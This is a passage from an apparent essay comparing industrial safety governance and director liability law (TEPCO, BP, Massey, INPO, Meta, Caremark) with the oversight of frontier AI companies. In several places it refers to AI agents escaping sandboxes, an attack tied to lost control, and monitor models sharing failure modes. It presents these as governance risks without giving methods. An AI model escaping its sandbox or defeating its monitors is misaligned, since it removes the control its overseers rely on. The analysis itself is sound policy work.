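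In Delaware, TEPCO's executives would probably have won under either court's view of the science, because asking engineers to study a warning is not consciously disregarding it. Ordering a study is a normal response to a doubtful forecast, but it is also a convenient way to postpone spending money. Hamabe, a law professor who supports the 2022 judgment, thinks the executives looked for experts who would justify the delay. A board that orders a study can address that suspicion by setting a deadline and taking inexpensive precautions in the meantime.

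The shareholders appealed to Japan's Supreme Court, which does not appear to have ruled yet. In March 2025 the same court confirmed the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro on criminal negligence charges, partly over the deaths of 44 hospital patients during the evacuation. Katsumata had died the year before. The company is still losing lawsuits. In September 2026 a court in Osaka ordered it to pay about 90 million yen to 103 people, according to Adnkronos' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026).

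The High Court was less lenient toward future directors. According to Hamabe, it said courts should consider holding TEPCO's current directors liable if a similar accident happened again. The attack on Hugging Face put OpenAI's directors in a similar position.

### BP's good injury figures

BP's directors had encouraging safety figures that measured the wrong danger. On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which overflowed and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. At the urging of the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates such accidents, BP asked a panel led by former secretary of state James Baker to examine its five American refineries.

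The Baker Panel's report, published in January 2007, distinguished personal safety, which means preventing falls, burns and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which means keeping dangerous substances inside the tanks and pipes. BP had worked hard on personal safety, and its injury rate had improved. The panel found that BP had wrongly taken the lower injury rate as a sign that its major hazards were also under control.

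Boards can easily mistake a low injury rate for a low risk of disaster because small injuries are frequent enough to count. A refinery may have several a year but a large explosion only once in several decades, so five years of good injury figures are almost no evidence about the risk of an explosion. Better gloves will reduce injuries, but they won't stop a tower from overflowing and causing an explosion.

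Managers made the problem worse by combining figures as they passed them upwards, so the figures that reached the head of BP's refining business no longer showed how any one refinery was doing. The panel concluded that BP's board had not ensured that managers ran an effective process safety system. It recommended that the board appoint an independent monitor to report to it for at least five years, and BP did so.

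An AI company could repeat this mistake with the share of harmful requests that its chatbot refuses. That figure is easy to measure and will probably improve from one model to the next. But it is weak evidence of whether the company's agents can escape from a sandbox, and an average across all models could hide one that is much worse than the others.

BP's monitor was responsible for refineries, not drilling. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that BP had hired to drill a well in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and killed 11 people. Managers from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work.

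Shareholders brought derivative suits in the United States, arguing that BP's directors had ignored red flags such as the Texas City explosion and a 2006 pipeline leak in Alaska. But BP is a British company, so the claims depended on the Companies Act. A federal judge in Houston dismissed them in 2011, ruling that England was the proper place to hear them, and an appeals court agreed in 2013. Nobody seems to have taken the claims to England, where a shareholder would have needed a court's permission to continue.

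As a result, no court decided whether BP's directors had breached their duties. The chief executive, Tony Hayward, lost his job in 2010. BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter and eventually spent more than $60 billion on the disaster.

### Massey Energy and repeated violations

Massey Energy's directors had been warned about the danger that later killed 29 miners, and the warnings concerned clear violations of law. On 5 April 2010, methane and coal dust exploded in the company's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. Investigators blamed basic failures, including poor ventilation and not covering the coal dust with crushed rock to stop it from burning.

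Two miners had died in a fire at another Massey mine in 2006, and the subsidiary that ran it pleaded guilty to safety crimes. In 2008 Massey settled an earlier derivative suit by agreeing, among other things, to strengthen the board's safety committee. Federal inspectors then cited Upper Big Branch for serious violations more often than almost any other American mine. They could impose stricter enforcement on mines with a pattern of violations, but a computer error kept Upper Big Branch off the list of candidates.

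In 2011 shareholders asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to stop Massey's sale to a competitor, Alpha Natural Resources, because the sale would probably end their right to sue the directors. Leo Strine, who later wrote the Blue Bell judgment, heard the case. He thought the shareholders had adequately alleged that the directors knowingly allowed lawbreaking for profit, and wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". But he refused to block the sale, because he thought the claims would be hard to prove at trial and even a good result would be worth little compared with a deal of about $7 billion.

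The sale went ahead, and the right to sue Massey's directors passed to Alpha. In 2017 the Court of Chancery dismissed the former shareholders' claims, partly because they no longer owned Massey shares. Alpha paid $265 million to settle a separate suit by investors who said Massey had misled them about safety, and reached a $209 million settlement with prosecutors. If a competitor bought a failing AI company after a disaster, an oversight suit against its directors could also be dismissed, even if the evidence against them was strong.

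Don Blankenship, the chief executive and chair of the board, had received daily reports of safety violations. In December 2015 a federal jury convicted him of conspiring to wilfully violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanour, but acquitted him of more serious charges about false statements. The judge imposed the maximum sentence of a year in prison and a $250,000 fine. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the crime caused the explosion, because the mine safety rules were specific and violating them deliberately was itself a crime. California's SB 53, by contrast, has only civil penalties, which apply to the developer.

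### Inspections by other nuclear operators

American nuclear companies adopted much more demanding supervision after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Within nine months they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, which includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, watches operators at work for about two weeks, compares what it sees with the industry's best practice, and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

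The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends its inspection results to the company's chief executive and can take its concerns to the board if the response is inadequate. Chief executives also learn at private meetings how their plants compare with everyone else's. INPO does not publish the ratings, partly so that staff will speak frankly to the inspectors.

INPO's ratings also affect the cost of insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by nuclear operators, covers damage to their plants but not directors' own liability. It requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when setting premiums. A poor rating therefore gives the board a financial problem as well as an engineering one, and a director does not need to understand reactors to ask why the company pays more than other operators.

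The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. Federal law also gives operators a financial stake in each other's safety, because every reactor operator must contribute if an accident causes damage beyond the plant's own liability insurance.

Rees also shows the limits of private pressure. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a harsh assessment to the owner's board, and the company's two most senior executives left soon after. The directors acted once the plant was losing money and a regulator could keep it closed.

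Japan founded a similar body, the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute (JANSI), in 2012, after Fukushima. It did not prevent a scandal at the Hamaoka plant, where Chubu Electric had manipulated the earthquake data that determine how strong a reactor must be. FACTA's *ソフトバンクが本命／東電にKKRら外部資本導入で崩れ去る「九電力体制」* (2026) reports that the company ignored repeated internal complaints until an outside tip led the regulator to investigate in 2025. It also quotes a nuclear scientist asking whether JANSI had been any use at all. J-CAST ニュース's *浜岡原発のデータ不正に12億円の料金過大徴収 中部電力「不祥事まみれ」でも揺るがない経営、賃上げも続く* (2026) reports that three current and former presidents of Chubu Electric announced their resignations in September 2026 and that the company withdrew its application to restart the plant.

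Peer reviewers are good at noticing sloppy work, but they depend heavily on the records a company shows them and may not notice if engineers chose the data to get the answer they wanted. An AI company could likewise report only the tests its model passed, so visiting reviewers would also need to see the tests it left out.

### What the OECD asks of senior leaders

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published *Corporate Governance for Process Safety* in 2012 for leaders of companies that handle dangerous substances. Under this voluntary guidance, leaders should know what could go wrong, what systems exist to prevent it, and how they know that those systems work.

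The last of these is the hardest, and BP's board failed at it. The OECD wants leaders to monitor both lagging indicators, which count past failures, and leading indicators, which show whether safeguards are weakening. At a refinery, leaks are a lagging indicator and overdue safety-valve inspections are a leading one. A board that sees overdue inspections rise for three quarters in a row can act before there is a leak.

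At an AI company, lagging indicators would include the number of times agents escaped their sandboxes. Leading indicators might include the share of test runs without monitoring, the number of overdue security fixes, and how long staff take to respond to an alarm. A company can measure these without a theory of how AI models work. But directors should not judge managers by the totals alone, because that gives managers a reason to stop looking for escapes.

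The OECD also asks leaders to consider process safety when they cut budgets, reorganise or buy another business. These decisions often reach a board as purely financial proposals. When OpenAI changed who assessed its models' catastrophic risks in 2026, a board following this guidance would have asked who now had each responsibility and whether any had been left unassigned.

### Robinson's comparison

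David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 of its model launches, resigned in autumn 2026. In an essay for The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, he argued that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerged. He wrote that "the time for trial and error is over," according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

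Robinson wants AI companies to operate like nuclear plants and airlines, with redundant safeguards and slow planning, so that an inevitable human mistake "does not open a door to disaster" (quoted in Japan Today, *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*). *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes another line from Robinson: "AI companies don't know how – but other people do".

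OpenAI replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Constantin reports that a spokesperson also said the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra a few days before Robinson's essay supports the claim about holding models back. But a pause helps only if someone notices the danger in time, and Robinson was mostly worried about what happens when someone makes a mistake. The promised security and monitoring address that worry better because they could add safeguards that work even when a manager misjudges a model.

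Redundancy can greatly reduce risk. If three safeguards each fail 1 time in 100, and they fail independently, all three fail together 1 time in a million. But if a single cause can disable all of them, the chance that all three fail may be close to 1 in 100. Fukushima had several emergency generators, but many were in places that the same tsunami could flood.

AI safeguards may share weaknesses too. A company might use one model to monitor an agent and another to check the first model's reports. If all three come from the same training process and one wrongly classifies an action as harmless, the others may do the same. A limit on internet access that does not depend on any model's judgement would probably fail for different reasons and so add more protection.

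In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, the alarm on 27 June worked but staff let the test continue, which supports Robinson's point about human error. A rule requiring staff to stop, like the one at the fictional company Hazel, would have helped more than another monitor.

### What carries over to AI

The comparison has limits, because nuclear, oil and mining companies know much more about how their disasters happen than AI developers do. Engineers know that methane can explode when it makes up about 5% to 15% of the air, so an inspector can measure the danger. Nobody has a comparable measurement for how close a model is to escaping its developer's control. Unlike a methane leak, deliberate misuse of a model also involves an adversary, such as a terrorist, who will look for a way around its safeguards.

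Older industries also have long records of accidents and near misses. A nuclear company can use many years of operating data from many plants to estimate how often a pump fails. AI companies have only begun to build such a record, and the more than 80 losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI are hard to interpret. Models also change so quickly that a failure rate measured last year may not apply to current agents.

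Older industries are regulated much more heavily than frontier AI, though their regulators have not always used their powers well. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, whereas an auditor under the new Illinois law on frontier AI can only report what it finds. But Massey kept operating the Upper Big Branch mine despite hundreds of citations.

| Practice | What it depends on | Use at an AI company now |
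| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting catastrophic hazards separately from everyday faults | A decision by the board | Possible at once |
| Showing directors each site's or model's results, not just an average | Access to the original figures | Possible at once |
| Taking cheap precautions while experts study a warning | Someone with authority to order them | Possible at once |
| Counting near misses | A clear definition, which companies must share if they want to compare results | Possible inside one company |
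| Peer review | Experienced reviewers, frank access and some agreement on good practice | Possible for security and incident response; harder for judging whether a model is safe |
| Basing insurance premiums on safety ratings | Evidence that the ratings predict losses | Probably too early |
| Setting a numerical limit on the chance of disaster | Known failure mechanisms and reliable failure rates | Possible for some computer systems; very uncertain for loss of control |

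Competition is another obstacle to peer review. After Deepwater Horizon, a presidential commission recommended that oil companies create a safety body modelled on INPO, but recognised that they competed more directly than nuclear operators and had more trade secrets to protect. In 2011 the industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety within the American Petroleum Institute, its lobbying group, although the commission had wanted a body independent of the institute.

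AI companies compete at least as fiercely, and an engineer from Google who spent two weeks checking OpenAI's sandboxes could also learn a lot about how it trains its models. Reviewers could begin with alarms, access controls and emergency drills, which reveal less about training. Legislators could give the companies a stronger reason to cooperate by copying the nuclear rule that makes every operator contribute after a severe accident. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each had to help pay for a catastrophe caused by any of them, their directors would want to know how carefully the other two were working.

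## Whether personal liability changes what directors do

Directors who expect to pay for a disaster have a reason to prevent it, but directors of large American companies almost never pay personally, because the company's charter, money and insurers protect them. If the duty of oversight makes directors more careful, it probably does so mainly in other ways, such as exposing what they knew.

### Who pays before a director does

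The standard charter clause covers only carelessness, so a director accused of bad faith has to look elsewhere for help.

A director's first protection is indemnification, the company's promise to cover the director's costs. Section 145 of the Delaware General Corporation Law limits it. If an outsider sues a director who acted in good faith, the company may pay the legal fees, any settlement and any damages. In a derivative suit it may normally pay only the legal fees, because the damages are owed to the company and it would be paying itself.

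Anthropic's stock market filing included an indemnification contract (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Section 145 probably stops Anthropic from paying a derivative settlement for its directors, whatever that contract promises.

Companies buy directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, and Delaware lets these policies cover losses that the company itself could not legally pay. Policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, but often only after a court has established it in a final ruling. In *RSUI v. Murdock* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the state's public policy does not forbid insurance even for fraud.

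| Cost to the director | Can the company pay? | Can D&O insurance pay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal fees in a derivative suit | Usually | Yes |
| Settlement of a derivative suit | Generally not | Yes, and it normally does |
| Damages for bad faith in a derivative suit | Generally not | Depends on the policy's exclusions |
| Settlement with people a product injured | Yes, if the director acted in good faith | Often not, because many D&O policies exclude claims for bodily injury |

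Both sides therefore have good reason to settle, as Boeing's directors and shareholders did with money from the directors' insurers. The directors keep their savings, and the shareholders collect from an insurer with far more money than any director. If the shareholders went to trial and proved deliberate wrongdoing, they might lose the insurance and be able to collect only from the directors' own assets.

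Insurers could change this by refusing to cover AI. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for D&O and some other policies, which removes coverage for claims arising from the use or development of AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG and Great American had also asked American regulators to approve AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them yet.

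A clause like Berkley's would make D&O insurance nearly worthless at a company that does little except develop AI. Capable people might refuse to join its board without some replacement for that insurance. A rich company could set up its own insurance subsidiary, which Delaware has allowed for this purpose since 2022, but then the company's money would again protect the directors.

### How often shareholders win, and who has paid

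Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Victory, Blue Bell Trial Shape Board Oversight Duties* (2026) reports that oversight claims "rarely succeed" but gives no success rate. Such a rate would be hard to interpret because shareholders choose which disasters to sue over, and a case that survives dismissal may still end in a small settlement.

Recent rulings have been mixed. In *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* (2025), which followed a drug company's bankruptcy, the Court of Chancery dismissed the claim that directors had ignored red flags. But it allowed a claim that they lacked an adequate reporting system to proceed, along with some red-flag claims against two officers, according to the law firm Sidley (2026). In *Marchner v. B. Riley Financial*, the court ruled that shareholders cannot use oversight claims to second-guess failed investments or to blame directors for outsiders' misconduct, according to Sidley's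 *Caremark Claims Limited* (2026). This ruling reinforces the SolarWinds judge's doubts about holding directors liable for outsiders' crimes.

The Blue Bell case, over contaminated ice cream, went to trial in February 2026. At closing arguments on 28 July, Judge Nathan Cook asked whether "loose, unwritten expectations" about what managers should report could satisfy the board's oversight duty. The directors' lawyer answered that even if the board had utterly failed to oversee food safety, the shareholders still had to prove that the directors knew they were failing. Cook had not ruled by mid-August. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors highly probable, although their testimony had raised doubts about the company's reporting system.

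The best-known count of personal payments by directors is in *Outside Director Liability* (2006), by the law professors Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner. They found only thirteen cases in about 25 years, starting in 1980, in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or legal costs themselves. The count is old and may miss payments that stayed private, but thousands of companies had outside directors throughout that period.

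The largest payments followed two accounting scandals. Twelve former WorldCom directors paid about $25 million of their own money, and ten former Enron directors paid $13 million. In both cases investors had sued under securities law, which protects buyers of shares or bonds from misleading information.

Anthropic's directors took on a similar exposure when the company sold shares to the public in November. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue directors over a materially false statement in the offering documents without proving bad faith, though directors have a defence if they investigated reasonably. Anthropic's filing contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Section 11 gives directors a strong reason to describe a danger accurately but no direct reason to reduce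 it.

### The Meta trial

Mark Zuckerberg and ten other current and former directors and officers of Meta went on trial in the Court of Chancery on 16 July 2025, in a suit by shareholders seeking $8 billion. The suit arose from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a British political consulting firm secretly obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook, as Meta was then called, paid a $5 billion fine to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law.

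KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case* reports that the shareholders' main oversight claim was that the directors let Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, run an illegal data-harvesting business. The shareholders also accused Zuckerberg of trading on inside information. The defendants denied all the allegations and said Cambridge Analytica had deceived the company.

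According to Claims Journal (2025), the shareholders also claimed that the directors had Meta pay the FTC too large a fine to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. If that was true, Meta's money had protected its chief executive before any shareholder sued.

The parties settled on the second day, before Zuckerberg testified. The terms, made public in November, required a $190 million payment to Meta, and D&O insurers paid all of it. The board also agreed to change its policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblowers. No one had to admit wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law*. A judge approved the deal in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M*, 2026).

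The settlement was about 2.4% of what the shareholders asked for. Their lawyers planned to request up to 30% of the settlement, plus $4.8 million in expenses, which would leave Meta with about $128 million. Since companies usually pay the premiums on D&O insurance, Meta's shareholders probably helped fund their own recovery.

The settlement is weak evidence about whether the claims had merit, because settlements reflect the cost and embarrassment of a trial as well as its likely result. It is much better evidence about who pays, since insurers covered the whole amount even in a trial over one of the most notorious privacy scandals.

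### A $500 threat

Suppose a director thinks there is a 1% chance that the company will cause a disaster. If it does, there is a 10% chance that an oversight suit survives dismissal. If the suit survives, there is a 5% chance that the director personally pays $10 million. The expected cost to the director is:

0.01 × 0.10 × 0.05 × $10,000,000 = $500

These probabilities are invented, but the result would have to be several hundred times larger to match what a large American company typically pays an outside director, which is more than $300,000 a year.

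The calculation leaves out several things a real director would care about. A lawsuit can last a decade, as Blue Bell's has, and opposing lawyers can question a director under oath for days. A $10 million payment could also ruin someone, so many people would give up much more than $500 to avoid the risk.

Reputation probably matters more to directors than personal liability. In *Accountability of Independent Directors* (2014), Francois Brochet and Suraj Srinivasan studied securities suits from 1996 to 2010 and found that shareholders named about 11% of the sued companies' independent directors as defendants. Those directors later received more votes against them and were more likely to leave the board. Investors may have named the directors they already thought were worst, so the lawsuits did not necessarily cause all of the opposing votes and departures.

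If insurers excluded AI and the chance of paying personally rose from 5% to 50%, the expected cost would rise to $5,000. If earlier warnings also made the suit five times as likely to survive, it would be $25,000. Someone with a lot of money in the company's shares would still stand to gain much more than that from a successful release.

The total also matters less than what the director can do to reduce it. Suppose better safety work would halve the chance of disaster, saving the director $250, while better board minutes would cut the chance that a suit survives from 10% to 1%, saving $450. A director who cared only about personal liability would choose the minutes.

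### When the harm exceeds what anyone owns

Damages cannot deter much beyond the point where the defendant runs out of money. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell. Ten directors with $20 million each could pay at most $200 million in total, so they would stand to lose the same amount from a $1 billion disaster as from a $10 trillion one.

Companies have much more money, but the amount they can pay is also limited. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion. Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion faces a 1% chance of causing a $20 trillion disaster, and could remove that chance by spending $50 billion. The expected harm is $200 billion, so the precaution is well worth the money. But the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. If its directors considered only that loss, they would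 refuse to spend the $50 billion.

The threat of paying damages afterwards cannot deter directors from risking a catastrophe in which an AI system kills nearly everyone, because no court would remain to order payment. The directors would probably die too, which gives them a far stronger reason for caution than any lawsuit could. But each of them would be weighing one life, and perhaps a family, against the benefits of going ahead. That leaves out the harm to everyone else, which liability is supposed to make directors consider.

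A rule meant to prevent the worst disasters has to apply before they happen, for example by penalising reckless conduct or responding to near misses. The Caremark duty does this poorly, because a shareholder seeking damages must show that the company suffered a loss.

### Delaware's new law, and the companies leaving

Delaware made oversight claims harder to prepare in March 2025, when it passed Senate Bill 21 (SB 21). Some companies had left the state or considered leaving because a Delaware judge had canceled Elon Musk's $56 billion Tesla pay package, which the Delaware Supreme Court later restored.

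SB 21 narrows what shareholders can obtain through a section 220 records request. They can generally get formal records, such as board minutes and the materials directors received in connection with board actions, but usually not emails. A judge can order more if the company did not keep minutes, or if a shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that particular records are essential.

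A case like Blue Bell's might survive these limits, because the shareholder relied largely on what the minutes did not mention. A request like the one Boeing's shareholders made would probably produce far fewer pages today. If a safety committee read an alarming report and did nothing, the company might also argue that the report was not connected with any "actions taken", even though inaction is the basis of a red-flag claim.

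*Giuliano* suggests that access to records can matter a great deal. The plaintiff was an administrator for the bankrupt company, not a shareholder. Ekiner and Felger (2025), in *Post-Bankruptcy Regulatory Compliance Claims Against Corporate Officers Stand after ‘Caremark’ Claim Challenge*, were not surprised that the claims survived, given the administrator's advantage in information. An AI company's shareholders would not have that advantage unless a prosecutor, a journalist or another lawsuit had already made the documents public.

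In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*, the Delaware Supreme Court in early 2026 upheld the part of SB 21 that protects certain deals with controlling shareholders. The challenge did not concern the law's limits on records, so the court did not settle how far judges should enforce them.

Companies can also reincorporate in a state that protects directors more. Tesla and SpaceX moved to Texas in 2024, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced in 2025 that it would follow. The software company Dropbox moved to Nevada, where a director normally owes damages only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. Texas adopted a similar rule for listed companies in 2025.

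Consciously refusing to monitor a dangerous model might count as intentional misconduct in either state, but a shareholder could find it harder to prove there than in Delaware. A board also takes little legal risk by reincorporating outside Delaware. In *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the business judgment rule protected TripAdvisor's decision to reincorporate in Nevada, because the directors were not trying to escape any particular lawsuit.

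### Better boards or better paperwork

People who think the duty works do not usually claim that directors fear bankruptcy. In *Saints and Sinners* (1997), the law professor Edward Rock argued that Delaware judges influence directors largely through the stories in their opinions, which praise some people by name and criticise others. Lawyers then repeat the lessons to their clients. If he is right, *Marchand* may have changed hundreds of boards even though no Blue Bell director had paid anything.

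A second Boeing case gives this view some support. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors again, and Morgan Zurn, the judge from the first case, dismissed the suit in August 2026. By then, according to Bloomberg Law, the board was receiving information on staffing, quality, the supply chain and production risks. Zurn concluded that managers had been working on a continuing problem and that the directors had not ignored a red flag.

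Boeing's board received almost no such reports before the Lion Air crash in 2018. Regulators, customers and two fatal crashes would all have pushed the board to improve, so the first lawsuit explains only part of the improvement. The new reports protected the directors from liability, but they did not prevent the manufacturing fault that made the panel blow out.

Yehonatan Shiman's *How Caremark Has Become Oversized* (2026), published on CLS Blue Sky Blog, is more critical of the oversight duty. Shiman begins with the Meta trial, perhaps the first trial of an oversight claim against a public company's director. The case is a good example for anyone who thinks the duty has outgrown its purpose. William Allen devised it in 1996 for sustained failures of oversight, and Meta's shareholders used it to demand $8 billion from eleven people over a scandal that regulators had already punished.

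The oversight duty has expanded what shareholders can allege much more than what directors pay. The Meta defendants risked an enormous verdict and paid nothing. This could combine the drawbacks of personal liability with those of having none, if good candidates avoid boards because of the threat while experienced directors learn from the outcome that insurers will pay.

The complaint about paperwork is harder to dismiss. James Beha, a lawyer who advises boards to do the work as well as document it, told Bloomberg Law that in these cases "you have the ability to fulfill the evidentiary record in advance".

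Patrick Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank, argues that even a decision to adopt another company's AI can trigger the duty of oversight. He recommends the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, which is voluntary and has 72 subcategories. A company could document its work on every subcategory and still not discover that its AI agents can access the internet.

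Paperwork is still useful. Someone has to write the page on containing AI agents, and an engineer who knows it is false may object. A dated record also lets an auditor or a later director check what happened. But a board may spend its limited time on what a judge would want to see, and a judge can recognise a missing committee much more easily than a badly designed safety test.

Research on state laws gives some reason to think liability affects directors' conduct even when they rarely pay. *What Happens in Nevada?* (2014), by Michal Barzuza and David Smith, found that companies incorporated in Nevada, where the law shields directors from most personal liability, were 30% to 40% more likely than others to publish accounts they later had to correct. Companies with weaker controls may have chosen Nevada because of its law, so the law may not have caused the difference.

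*Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* (2021), by Chen Lin, Sibo Liu and Gustavo Manso, has a stronger design. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states made derivative suits harder to bring by requiring shareholders, in every case, to ask the board to sue before filing suit themselves. The states acted at different times, so the study could compare companies before and after each change. Companies that faced less threat of litigation spent more on research and produced more valuable patents.

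The threat of suits seems to discourage some risk-taking. At an AI company, it might discourage a reckless training run, or only a useful experiment that would look bad in court. Neither study measured disasters or separated oversight claims from other suits against directors.

### Other ways to hold someone responsible

Since 2016, Britain's Senior Managers Regime has required each senior manager of a bank to have a written statement of responsibilities. If something goes wrong in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime covers most top executives and the outside director who chairs the risk committee.

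In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that the main supplier was ready. British rules generally forbid a bank to pay such a fine for its managers or to insure against it, so an individual can lose more money from an £81,620 fine than from a $190 million settlement that insurers pay.

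An AI version of the regime would suit the events before the Hugging Face attack fairly well. A regulator could ask who was responsible for containing OpenAI's agents in June 2026, and whether that person took reasonable steps after the alarm. The regulator could act after a near miss, without waiting for a shareholder to sue or the company to lose money. Someone would still have to decide what steps were reasonable, which is harder for a new kind of AI agent than for a bank's computer system. Managers might also protect themselves by collecting sign-offs, so the paperwork problem would remain.

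American food and drug law goes further and allows the conviction of an executive who did not know about the violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over rodents in a Baltimore warehouse. Prosecutors had to show that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. He was fined only $250, but later defendants have gone to prison. Jack DeCoster and his son Peter, executives of the egg producer Quality Egg, each received a three-month sentence after a salmonella outbreak in 2010.

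In 2023, almost three years before the shareholders' suit reached trial, Blue Bell's former chief executive, Paul Kruse, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour under the same law and agreed to pay $100,000.

Criminal liability of this kind is hard to insure against, and prison affects rich directors as well as poor ones. But such liability requires a clear rule that the company can break, such as a ban on rodents in a warehouse, and no law yet sets a maximum acceptable chance of an AI agent escaping. Punishing people who neither knew of a danger nor acted carelessly also seems unfair to many lawyers, and it could drive cautious executives out of the industry.

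Strict liability would make the company pay for the harm. Victims would have to prove that an AI system caused their injuries, but not that the company had been careless. Good board minutes would be no defence, so the company could save money only by having fewer or smaller accidents. Shareholders would then have a financial reason to choose careful directors, at least for harms the company could afford to pay for.

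In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes extending this to harms too large for any company to pay for. He recommends strict liability, compulsory insurance, and extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been far worse.

Suppose an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $100 trillion in damage, an expected harm of $100 million, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $50 million accident. To make the company's expected liability include the full $100 million, a court would have to add $100 billion in damages whenever the smaller accident happened.

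That is 2,000 times the victims' loss. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional, so a proposal on this scale would face serious legal trouble. A $100 billion award would also bankrupt many companies, which brings back the limit Weil is trying to avoid. The jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If it settled on one in ten million, the extra damages would fall to $10 billion.
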